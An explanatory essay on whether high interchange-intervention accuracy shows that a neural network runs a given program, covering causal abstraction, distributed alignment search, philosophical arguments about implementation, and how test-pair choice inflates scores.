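# Does high interchange-intervention accuracy show that a neural network runs a given program?

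## How interchange interventions test a program against a network

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and lets the altered run continue. The researcher then compares its output with a prediction based on a hypothesis of the form "this network runs that program", where a program (or algorithm) is a step-by-step computation with named intermediate results. Such hypotheses are central to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover readable algorithms from trained networks. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output.

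Researchers have reported scores of up to 100%. How strongly such a score supports the claim that the network runs the program depends on how it was calculated, so it helps to go through the test one part at a time.

### Why correct outputs leave the program open

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab starts with a network that always adds three numbers correctly. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both programs give the same sum on every input, so no test set can distinguish them.

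Looking inside the network can help test whether it runs a given program. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two. The researcher alters the network's run on one input, the *base*, using a value from its run on another, the *source*. If the base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the program's S is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 4 with the 9 during the base run makes the program return 9 + 5 = 14. This is a rather specific prediction, because the base normally gives 9 and the source 15.

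The researcher then makes the same swap at the place in the network where S is supposed to be. An output of 14 is some evidence for the hypothesis. If that place instead carries the sum of the last two numbers, the output is 1 + 11 = 12, and the hypothesis fails in a way that ordinary inputs could not have revealed. An output of 12 would not show what the place does carry, since a place carrying only the first number also gives 12 (4 + 3 + 5). One swap rarely settles much, so researchers run thousands.

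### Writing a program as a causal model

To derive such predictions mechanically, researchers write the program as a *causal model*, a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Input variables hold what the user supplies, intermediate variables hold the results of intermediate steps, and output variables hold the answer. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules unchanged.

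The standard example in this literature is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the answer is True when the two pairs match in kind, both equal or both unequal:

$$y = ((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4))$$

So (A, A, B, B) is True, (A, B, C, D) is True as well, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The obvious program has two intermediate variables:

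$$V_1 = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad V_2 = (x_3 = x_4), \qquad y = (V_1 = V_2)$$

Fixing $V_1$ to False on the input (A, A, B, B) changes the output to False, although the objects stay the same. No input could put the program in that state, because $V_1$ now marks two identical objects as different. The extra evidence comes from what the program implies about situations like this, which never arise in ordinary use.

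A neural network is also a causal model. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its *activations*, from the input or the previous layer's activations, using weights fixed by training. The activations are the model's variables, and the arithmetic that computes them is its rules. Testing the hypothesis therefore means comparing a small, readable causal model with a large, opaque one to see whether matched interventions have matched effects. If they do, the small model is a *causal abstraction* of the large one.

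### One swap, worked by hand

Here is a network small enough to follow with a pencil. Code the objects as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and write ReLU for the function that keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. The first layer has four neurons:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

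Two more neurons follow, and then the output $o$, where a positive number means True:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c - d), \quad o = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(e - f) - \mathrm{ReLU}(f - e)$$

The hypothesis pairs the program variable $V_1$ with neurons $a$ and $b$ together. In this example, the base is (2, 2, 1, 3) and the source is (3, 1, 2, 2).

| Run | Program | Network |
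|---|---|---|
| Base alone | V₁ True, V₂ False, output False | a, b = 0, 0; c, d = 0, 2; e, f = 1, 0; o = −0.5 (False) |
| Source alone | V₁ False, V₂ True, output False | a, b = 2, 0; c, d = 0, 0; e, f = 0, 1; o = −0.5 (False) |
| Base with the source's value swapped in | V₁ False, V₂ False, output True | a, b = 2, 0; c, d = 0, 2; e, f = 0, 0; o = 0.5 (True) |

The answer for both inputs is False, but the swap changes the output to True in both the program and the network. Every such swap in this network will give the same output as in the program, because $a$ and $b$ affect the output only through $e$, and $e$ is 1 exactly when the first two objects are the same.

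The result depends on how the researcher pairs variables with neurons, as well as on the network. Suppose the researcher had paired $V_1$ with neuron $a$ alone, and used (1, 3, 2, 2) as the source. There $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 2, so copying $a$ changes nothing and the output stays False, while the program predicts True. The test fails even though the network contains the variable, because $a$ and $b$ hold it together and the researcher copied only $a$. Every claim of this kind therefore includes a *site*, which is the layer and position of the intervention, and a choice of activations within it.

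Even a toy example like this has many possible swaps. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) count them for a hand-built network with three kinds of object. The network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source for swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both intermediate variables at once from two different sources.

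### From single swaps to a score

IIA counts the agreements. Write $P$ for the program and $V$ for one of its intermediate variables, $N$ for the network and $Z$ for the activations that the researcher has paired with $V$. Let $P_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ be the program's output on base $b$ after $V$ has taken the value it has on source $s$, and read $N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b)$ in the same way for the network. Over a set $X$ of inputs,

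$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\, s \,\in\, X} \mathbf{1}\{\, P_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) \,\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ. If base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy.

That IIA measures something beyond accuracy is clear from an example by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The task is logical AND: two inputs, and the output is True only if both are True. The program copies the first input into $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, then combines them. The network has two hidden neurons, with True coded as 1 and False as 0:

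$$H_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad o = H_1 + H_2 - 1$$

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (False, True) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (False, False) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. To test it against the program, we pair $V_1$ with $H_1$ and $V_2$ with $H_2$. With base (False, True) and source (True, False), replacing $V_1$ with its source value makes both variables True, so the program returns True. The network takes $H_1 = 0.45$ from the source and keeps $H_2 = 0.50$ from the base, so its output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as False.

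Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap there are 32 aligned swaps. Six of them fail, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. As the table shows, each neuron carries a little of the other input, and the network needs that leakage to reach its threshold on (True, True). A swap that brings in a value from an input without the leakage falls slightly short. In four of the six failures the output is exactly 0, which is treated as False. If 0 counted as True, the same network would score 93.75%.

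Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on the swap itself, using the program's answer as the target. One update changed the weights slightly (0.45 became 0.5012, for example) and raised IIA to 100%. The four ordinary answers stayed the same, so the swaps distinguish two networks that behave identically on ordinary inputs.

They make the strong claim that if IIA is 1 over all pairs, the program explains how the network behaves. Below 1, they hold that a higher score better justifies reasoning about the program in place of the network. Interpretations of most published scores rely on this graded reading.

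### Variables that lie across neurons

So far each program variable has had its own neurons, but training doesn't guarantee this separation. A neuron can help represent several things at once, an idea that goes back to work on distributed representations in the 1980s. A variable may then lie along a direction in activation space that mixes many neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with another AND network. Its first layer simply turns the input by 20 degrees:

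$$H_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad o = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

This network also answers all four inputs correctly. With (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, we set $V_1$ in the program and $H_1$ in the network to their source values. The program returns True. The network combines 0.60 from the source with 0.94 from the base and outputs about −0.26, which means False. The two results differ, so this pairing of variables with neurons is wrong.

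If we rotate the pair $(H_1, H_2)$ back by 20 degrees, however, the new coordinates $(Y_1, Y_2)$ are exactly $(x_1, x_2)$. The base is then (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). We then replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1), and rotate forward again to the neurons. The output is 0.08, which counts as True. All the swaps now agree with the program. The network had both variables, but in coordinates rotated relative to its neurons, so a researcher who tested only neurons would have rejected a correct hypothesis.

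Working through the 32 swaps of the neuron pairing by hand shows that only two fail. The pairing therefore scores 93.75% even though it does not meet the definition.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns the rotation from data. The rotation is an example of an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations so that parts of them can be matched to program variables. ("Alignment" here is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) The researcher first fixes the program, the site, and the number of dimensions $k$ that each variable may occupy. One round of the search then goes as follows.

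1. Draw a base and a source, and run the program with the swap to get the output it predicts.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at the site, $h_b$ for the base and $h_s$ for the source.
3. Multiply both by the current rotation matrix $R$.
4. In the rotated base, overwrite the first $k$ coordinates with those of the rotated source, and leave the others alone.
5. Rotate back, put the result into the base run, and let the network finish.
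6. Compare the network's output with the program's prediction by means of a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the predicted answer.
7. Adjust $R$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient descent), and begin again with new pairs.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to a single formula. If $D$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the activations that go back into the network are

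$$h' = R^{-1}\big( D R\, h_s + (I - D) R\, h_b \big)$$

The program and network stay fixed throughout, and only $R$ changes. Because $R$ is a rotation, it preserves lengths and angles and so cannot bend the activation space. Non-linear invertible maps could replace $R$ in the same procedure and would allow far more freedom. To test two variables together, the researcher draws two sources and gives each variable its own block of coordinates.

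Earlier work had tried candidate sets of neurons one by one, and DAS made the search practical. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every choice of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds (19 years), whereas learning their rotation took 502 seconds.

### The first results

One test of the method used a hierarchical equality task. The network had three layers and received each object as a random vector. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered perfectly, even on objects that were not in its training data. Researchers then fitted rotations for three programs that each solve the task: one that computes both equalities, one that computes only the left equality and leaves the rest to the last step, and one that only carries the identity of the first object forward. The answers were balanced between True and False, so guessing scores about 0.5.

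| Program or method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Left equality only, DAS | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of first object, DAS | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Both equalities, best neurons from a limited search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

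The ranges cover layers of 16 and 32 neurons and several sizes of swapped subspace. The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with an intervention size of 8. No tested set of neurons came close to that score, which is good evidence that the two variables are distributed across neurons in this network.

They also tested whether the subspace for the left equality actually encoded the objects themselves rather than their equality. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace to look for the identity of the first object. It scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. From this they concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm", where "implements" means that the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

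The same follow-up test gave a different result on a language task. The network was BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word (such as "taxi" for "car"), with or without a negation. A program with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But when Geiger and colleagues applied a second rotation within the entailment subspace, they recovered the identity of the individual words with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They describe the subspace as a data structure holding the two words, so the IIA of 1.00, though measured correctly, did not mean that the network stored the relation between them.

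These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They are also the best of three runs with different random starting points. Geiger and colleagues report that the hierarchical-equality scores come from the pairs on which they trained the rotation, although they had built a test set of 19,200 pairs.

### The definition and the measurement

The theory behind the score is stricter than the score. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues call a program an exact (in their term, constructive) abstraction of a network, under a given pairing of variables, when the following holds for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network. Intervene on the network and translate the resulting state into the program's terms, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the program: the result must be the same. In symbols, with $\tau$ translating states and $\omega$ translating interventions,

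$$\tau(N_i) = P_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every permitted } i$$

A permitted intervention cannot set an activation to an arbitrary number. An activation counts as a value of a program variable only if some input produces it, because otherwise nobody could say which value it stands for. In practice, the permitted interventions are therefore interchange interventions. A single permitted swap on which the network and the program disagree refutes the claim, so the AND network with 81.25% accuracy fails the definition, as does the rotated network with 93.75% accuracy when the program's variables are paired with neurons.

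Since trained networks seldom pass a test like that, the theory also has a graded version. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define *approximate* abstraction, for which the researcher chooses a measure of distance between states, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a statistic to summarize the distances. IIA is the version that checks only whether the outputs are equal and takes the average. Other choices are legitimate. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) proposed taking the largest distance, so that the result depends on the worst swap. A network can average 98% and still fail completely on some swaps, and whether the average or the worst case matters depends on what the claim is for.

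A published IIA therefore differs from the definition because it is below 100% and is measured on sampled pairs, at one site, with a fitted map. Each of these differences needs its own check.

The definition covers all permitted swaps. Outside toy examples, nobody can run them all, and Geiger and colleagues noted in 2022 that one usually evaluates a random sample of pairs. This sample estimates the average accuracy under the distribution from which the pairs were drawn. It may miss failures that are rare under that distribution, and drawing pairs differently can change the score for the same network and map.

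The claim that a network runs a program also covers the whole path from input to output, but a score comes from only one place on that path. In the hierarchical-equality network, the two variables were present in layer 1, but a rotation could no longer find them by layer 3. This would be expected if the network had combined them by then, but the layer-1 score does not establish that it had. The formal definition allows the researcher to leave activations unmatched to any program variable, and in a large model nearly all of them are unmatched. The score does not measure what those activations do during the swap.

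The test departs most from the definition when the map is fitted. The definition applies to a given pairing, whereas DAS searches a vast space of pairings for one that gives a high score, then reports that score. Geiger and colleagues saw the danger and ran DAS on random, untrained networks that solved hierarchical equality no better than chance. The search gained nothing in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers of the input, even though there was no learned program to find. They took the experiment as reassurance that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. It is equally a warning, because modern language models have very large hidden layers, and a high score from one of them may be partly due to the size of the search space.

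## What it can mean to say that a network runs a program

Even if a researcher measures an IIA of 100% over every possible pair of inputs, what they can conclude depends on which of three claims they mean by "the network runs the program".

The *control claim* is that someone who intervenes on the network can steer it through the program's variables. In hierarchical equality, this means that some re-description of the activations contains a variable for "the first two objects are equal", and that changing this variable changes the answer as it would in the program. The *use claim* is that, when nobody intervenes, the network computes whether the first two objects are equal and its answer depends on the result. The *prediction claim* is that the network will process untested inputs, such as a new type of object, as the program does.

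IIA directly measures control, at least for the inputs and site tested. The use claim is stronger. If a network's answer depends on a stored comparison, some way of altering that comparison should alter the answer, so use normally implies control. A small circuit below shows that control doesn't imply use.

Prediction is somewhat separate from both. In the adding example, a program that adds in the wrong order still predicts every sum. A network might also use a variable exactly as a program does when the objects are faces, but do something quite different when they are arrows.

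### Rocks, walls and loose mappings

Philosophers encountered the difference between matching a program and running it long before large language models existed. They wanted to know whether a mind could be a program that the brain runs, so they needed to say when a physical system runs a program at all. *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out the simplest answer. A system runs a program if some function maps the system's physical states to the program's states such that, whenever the program would go from one state to another, the system goes from a state mapped to the first into a state mapped to the second.

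In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything satisfies a condition like this. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, so we can divide its history into seven one-minute stretches, $s_1$ to $s_7$. To match a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, we let A stand for "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B for "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. The same method works for every finite-state automaton without inputs (a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which), so the rock implements all of them.

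John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replies that a program also specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise. Putnam's mapping covers only one run, under the conditions of those seven minutes. In slightly different surroundings, the rock might have gone from an A state into a state outside the mapping. A machine may also have states C and D that this run never reached, and the mapping doesn't cover them. Putnam has therefore matched one trace of the automaton, but not most of its structure. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responded by defending only the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace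 of an automaton's run.

Interchange interventions test some of the possibilities that a trace leaves out. Putnam's mapping gives no reason to expect a rock to pass such a test.

However, Chalmers also shows that the right "what if" behaviour isn't enough by itself. Suppose a system contains a dial, which stays in whatever state someone sets it to, and a memory that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Such a system satisfies all the conditionals for *every* automaton with the same input-output behaviour. One of his examples is a machine that always outputs 0. With a dial and an input memory added, it counts as implementing an automaton that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. Each history of inputs has its own physical state, so whoever draws up the mapping can do all the primality testing themselves and assign to each physical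 state whatever state the prime-tester would have reached.

His solution is to use a *combinatorial-state automaton*, in which a state is a list of components, each with its own rule for how it depends on the others. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the components must behave correctly in every combination. This makes it much harder to satisfy the definition with a lookup table. In a false implementation, each component would have to record the previous values of all the others. With three components, the system would triple in size at every step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers is satisfied that no realistic system could pass this way. He would still like to exclude unrealistic ones, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

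This reply depends on the requirement of separate regions. Without it, one could define the "components" by an arbitrary mapping from the whole system, and the multi-part condition would reduce to the weaker one for undivided states. Chalmers suspects that the requirement is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves values around as space becomes free. The problem is worse for neural networks. The two equality variables that the rotation recovered in the previous section were both spread over the same neurons, so a strict rule about regions would exclude that network as well as the rock.

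Searle thought that causal requirements could probably block the conclusion that everything implements every program. He didn't think this would help, because he held that computational states, unlike mass, are not physical features and someone has to assign them. Chalmers accepts that an observer chooses which description to try, but holds that whether the system fits it is objective. This seems right for interchange interventions. A researcher chooses the program, the site and the kind of map, and then the network's output on a given swap either matches the program's or doesn't. The difficulty is how much freedom the researcher has in making those choices.

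### Implementation after a translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop the causal answer in a form that suits neural networks. Their key addition is a *translation*, a one-to-one re-description of a system's variables, of which an alignment map is an example. They then define implementation in two steps. Write $L$ for the network, $H$ for the program and $\mathcal{C}$ for the class of translations that we are prepared to allow:

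$$L \text{ implements } H \iff \text{for some } \tau \in \mathcal{C},\ H \text{ is a constructive abstraction of } \tau(L)$$

We first describe the network in new coordinates, and then group those coordinates into program variables, ignoring distinctions that aren't in the program. The result must pass the exact test from the previous section. This relation is called *abstraction-under-translation*.

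The definition drops the requirement of separate regions and instead requires the interventions themselves to be modular. It must be possible to set one program variable without changing the others, and setting two variables must give the same result in either order. Rotated coordinates meet this requirement even though each one mixes many neurons. But an intervention may look complicated in the original variables, because setting one translated variable can mean replacing the rules of several original variables at once.

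Whether a network counts as running a program now depends on which functions $\mathcal{C}$ contains. In the trained hierarchical-equality network, allowing rotations revealed a match that using only sets of neurons had not. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every one-to-one function, then under mild conditions any network can be matched to any program for its task, so Putnam's conclusion returns despite the causal requirements.

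### A circuit that passes without using the variable

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of tiny circuits for hierarchical equality. The inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$ are each 0 or 1, and elsewhere 1 also means True. The standard program, which they call $M$, is the one from the previous section with new names:

$$B_1 = (A_1 = A_2), \qquad B_2 = (A_3 = A_4), \qquad C = (B_1 = B_2)$$

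The other circuit, $M^*$, has different intermediate variables:

$$D_1 = (A_1 = A_2), \qquad D_2 = ((A_1 = A_2) = (A_3 = A_4)), \qquad C = D_2$$

Here the circuit computes $D_2$ directly from the four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. The circuit also computes $D_1$, but nothing downstream depends on it.

To recover the standard program from $M^*$, keep $D_1$ under the name $B_1$ and define

$$B_2 = (D_1 = D_2)$$

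This works because $D_2$ records whether the two comparisons agree. If the first pair is the same ($D_1 = 1$), then $D_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair is the same. If the first pair differs ($D_1 = 0$), then $D_2$ is 0 exactly when the second pair is the same. Either way, $D_1 = D_2$ exactly when $A_3 = A_4$. We can also recover $D_2$ from $B_1$ and $B_2$, since $D_2 = (B_1 = B_2)$, so the re-description is one-to-one.

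Now take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source, and swap $B_1$.

| Run of $M^*$ | $D_1, D_2$ | Translated: $B_1, B_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source alone | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with the source's $B_1$ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The standard program also gives 1 after this swap, so the swap counts as a success. But $D_2$ was 0 in both original runs, and the swap has written a 1 into it. That 1 arises because the alignment map, in translating back, carries out the last step of the standard program. It compares the new $B_1$ with the old $B_2$, and since they match, it stores a 1 in $D_2$, which the output copies.

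The same thing happens with every other pair, because translating back always sets $D_2$ to $(B_1 = B_2)$. IIA is therefore 100% for $B_1$, for $B_2$ and for both together. If we had copied $D_1$ alone, the output would never have changed. Under the program, it should change whenever base and source differ in $B_1$, which they do in 128 of the 256 ordered pairs, so IIA would have been 50%.

A rotation could not have produced this translation, because $B_2$ is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise, and no linear function of the two does this. Allowing only a narrower class of maps therefore helps, but it isn't enough. Even a rotation can combine a direction that only separates the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output (a *parasite feature*).

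Saying that $M^*$ runs two programs at once does not help either. Systems often do, and Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives the example of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. One version finds a remainder by repeated subtraction, while another requires the remainder but does not specify how to find it. Any program that implements the first version also implements the second, but not vice versa. The second version only leaves out detail from the first. The standard program for hierarchical equality, however, adds something to $M^*$, because it compares two stored results and $M^*$ never stores the result for the second pair.

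### When a variable represents something

When a swap succeeds, researchers often say that the network "represents" the program's variable. Geiger and colleagues take three conditions for this claim from earlier work by one of them, Harding. An internal state represents a property in a given task if it carries *information* about the property, the system *uses* that information to perform the task, and the state could *misrepresent* the property.

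In the standard program, $B_2$ meets all three conditions for the property "the second pair is the same". It is 1 exactly when $A_3$ and $A_4$ are equal, and the output depends on it. If we force it to 0 when $A_3$ and $A_4$ are both 1, it misrepresents them as different and the output is wrong too.

In $M^*$, the translated $B_2$ still carries perfect information, since $(D_1 = D_2)$ always shows whether the second pair is the same. The condition of use is harder to assess, because the output depends on $D_2$ alone and the circuit never computes whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ match. Geiger and colleagues suggest that an operation on the circuit carries the content here, rather than a set of activation values. To set $B_1$ to 0, for example, one fixes $D_1$ at 0 and changes the rule for $D_2$ so that it is 1 when $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ. To set $B_1$ to 1, one fixes $D_1$ at 1 and makes $D_2$ equal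 to 1 when $A_3$ and $A_4$ are the same. If the first pair is the same, setting $B_1$ to 1 changes nothing, and Geiger and colleagues think that the circuit was, in a sense, already representing sameness.

I don't think this reading can settle whether the information is used, because it defines use by what happens under intervention. If "use" means that the output depends on the information during ordinary runs, $B_2$ fails the condition in $M^*$.

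Misrepresentation matters most for scores just below 100%. Imagine a network that matches the standard program except on one pair of different objects. That pair puts the network into the state it normally has for identical objects, and the network then gives the wrong answer. We could write a revised program with an exception for that pair, and it would fit the network perfectly. Under the strict definition, the network implements the revised program and has made no mistake, although it seems natural to say it was mistaken about the pair.

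We can therefore speak of a mistake only if we prefer the less accurate program. Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons to prefer it. The standard program is simpler and may predict better, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Someone with an IIA of 98% faces the same choice. The failed swaps could be mistakes in running the hypothesised program, or the network could be running a different program that agrees with it most of the time, and we can't tell which from the average.

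### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that $M^*$ implements the standard program. They lean towards accepting abstraction-under-translation for any class of translations, because they think it guarantees control in principle. This fits the theory of explanation they use, *interventionism*, on which explaining something means identifying what would make a difference to it and how one could change it.

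They acknowledge a widespread intuition that $M^*$ doesn't "really" run the standard program, and they attribute it to our standards for good explanations. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one fixed input-output mapping, in one system at one time. But we rarely want only that. We have usually seen a small sample of a system's behaviour, we may want to know how it will change with further training, and the task itself often has vague boundaries. A useful explanation here has to predict new cases, and an arbitrary translation may not.

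Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child runs the standard program, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows, because the program already compares the items in the second pair and only needs to take arrows as input. If the child fails, the first test did not show a general ability, and the state we labelled "same" represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

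$M^*$ gives no reason to expect this, because it has no separate comparison of the second pair for the arrows to enter. Geiger and colleagues argue that for a program to predict well, its variables should correspond to "vehicles native to how the system works", and implementation in their minimal sense doesn't guarantee this.

One might instead tighten the definition of implementation, for example by allowing only "natural" variables or by requiring an independent theory of what the states represent. Geiger and colleagues point out that such restrictions need some justification beyond control and "what if" questions. Chalmers had similar doubts about excluding Putnam's odd physical states as unnatural, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude them.

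The opposing view is that control is necessary for a faithful account of a network but not sufficient. An account is *faithful* if it describes the process that produces the output in normal operation. Suppose someone asks whether a lending model relied on an applicant's postcode. Showing that an engineer can change the decision through a postcode variable in some re-description of the model doesn't answer the question, which is about how the model reached its actual decision. An account can give perfect control and still be wrong about this. It could even predict every new output correctly, as the wrong adding program does.

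For $M^*$ itself, I think this disagreement is about words. Both sides know the wiring and agree on the result of every swap. Removing $D_1$ doesn't settle the issue either. If we change $D_1$ from 1 to 0 and hold $D_2$ fixed, the output stays the same, which a critic can cite as proof that $D_1$ is idle. But under the translation, this change flips both $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the standard program's output also stays the same when both flip. Because the translation is exact, no experiment on $D_1$ and $D_2$ can refute it. The remaining question is whether "implements" should cover a case like this, and an author can resolve it by stating which meaning they intend.

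For a trained network, much of the dispute is about evidence, because nobody starts with a design that shows how the network works. It is a factual question whether the activations picked out by the map affect the output during ordinary runs, and whether the program's predictions hold for new kinds of input. Researchers who disagree about the word "implements" can still agree on which experiments would answer both questions, though the swaps behind a high IIA may not be among those experiments.

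The claim that the hierarchical-equality network "truly implements" its program is a control claim under the 2023 paper's own definition of "implements", and a perfect score at one site is good evidence of control on the pairs tested there. But "truly" suggests something closer to use. The restriction to rotations gives this stronger reading some support, because it excludes the translation that made $M^*$ pass.

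## Choosing the test pairs and reading the score

If the program predicts that a swap will leave the output unchanged, an intervention that has no effect still counts as a success towards IIA. The number of these successes in a test depends on the inputs the researcher drew.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Take a program with three true-or-false inputs and one intermediate variable $u$:

$$u = (a \text{ AND } b), \qquad y = (u \text{ OR } c)$$

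The program has 8 possible inputs, and therefore 64 ordered pairs of base and source. After a swap of $u$, it combines the source's $u$ with the base's $c$. If $c$ is True in the base, the output is True regardless of $u$, so the swap can change the output only when $c$ is False in the base and the two inputs differ in $u$.

A swap should change the output only if the input has $c$ False, as four of the eight inputs do. In three of these, $u$ is False, and the output should change to True with either of the two sources that have $a$ and $b$ both True, which gives 6 pairs. In the fourth, $u$ is True, and the output should change to False with any of the six sources that have $u$ False, which gives 6 more. So 12 of the 64 swaps should change the output, and the other 52 should leave it unchanged.

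Now suppose that a network solves this task and the researcher picks a site with no influence on the answer. Every swap there returns the base's own answer, which is correct 52 times out of 64. Doing nothing scores 81.25%. (The match with the AND network's score in the background section is accidental.)

This *do-nothing floor* depends on the distribution of the inputs. If $c$ is True with probability $q$, while $a$ and $b$ are still True half the time, the floor is $1 - 0.375\,(1 - q)$. For the same network and useless site, the floor is about 66% when $q = 0.1$ and about 96% when $q = 0.9$.

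A site with some influence is easy to overrate for the same reason. Suppose 58 of the 64 swaps succeed, which is 90.6%. All six failures could be among the 12 swaps that should have changed the output, in which case only half of those 12 succeeded.

### The floor and the ceiling

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy on *output-changing pairs*, those for which the swap changes the program's output. The useless site scores 0 on them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, called such pairs "impactful" and used them to map where BERT stores the relation between two phrases. If the test pairs are public, a reader who has only the overall score can still work out the floor by running the program on the pairs and counting how often the swap leaves its output unchanged. This doesn't require access to the network.

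The network's accuracy on the task sets a rough ceiling on interchange-intervention accuracy. A program that always solves the task predicts correct answers, and a network that gets 15% of its inputs wrong will often fail to produce them, with or without a swap.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used both limits to interpret their results for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asks Alpaca to say yes only if a price lies between two bounds, and Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. They fitted alignment maps for four programs that all solve the task, and estimated each floor by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. The last column below rescales each score as (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

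| Intermediate variables | Floor (approx.) | Best IIA | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Whether it is above the lower and below the upper bound | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Midpoint of the two bounds | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both bounds together, as an interval | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The gap between an IIA of 0.72 and one of 0.86 looks larger after rescaling. The interval program's score reaches about half of the available range, while the scores of the two programs that compare the price with a bound reach the top of it. All these scores are biased upward because they are the best over many sites and three training runs.

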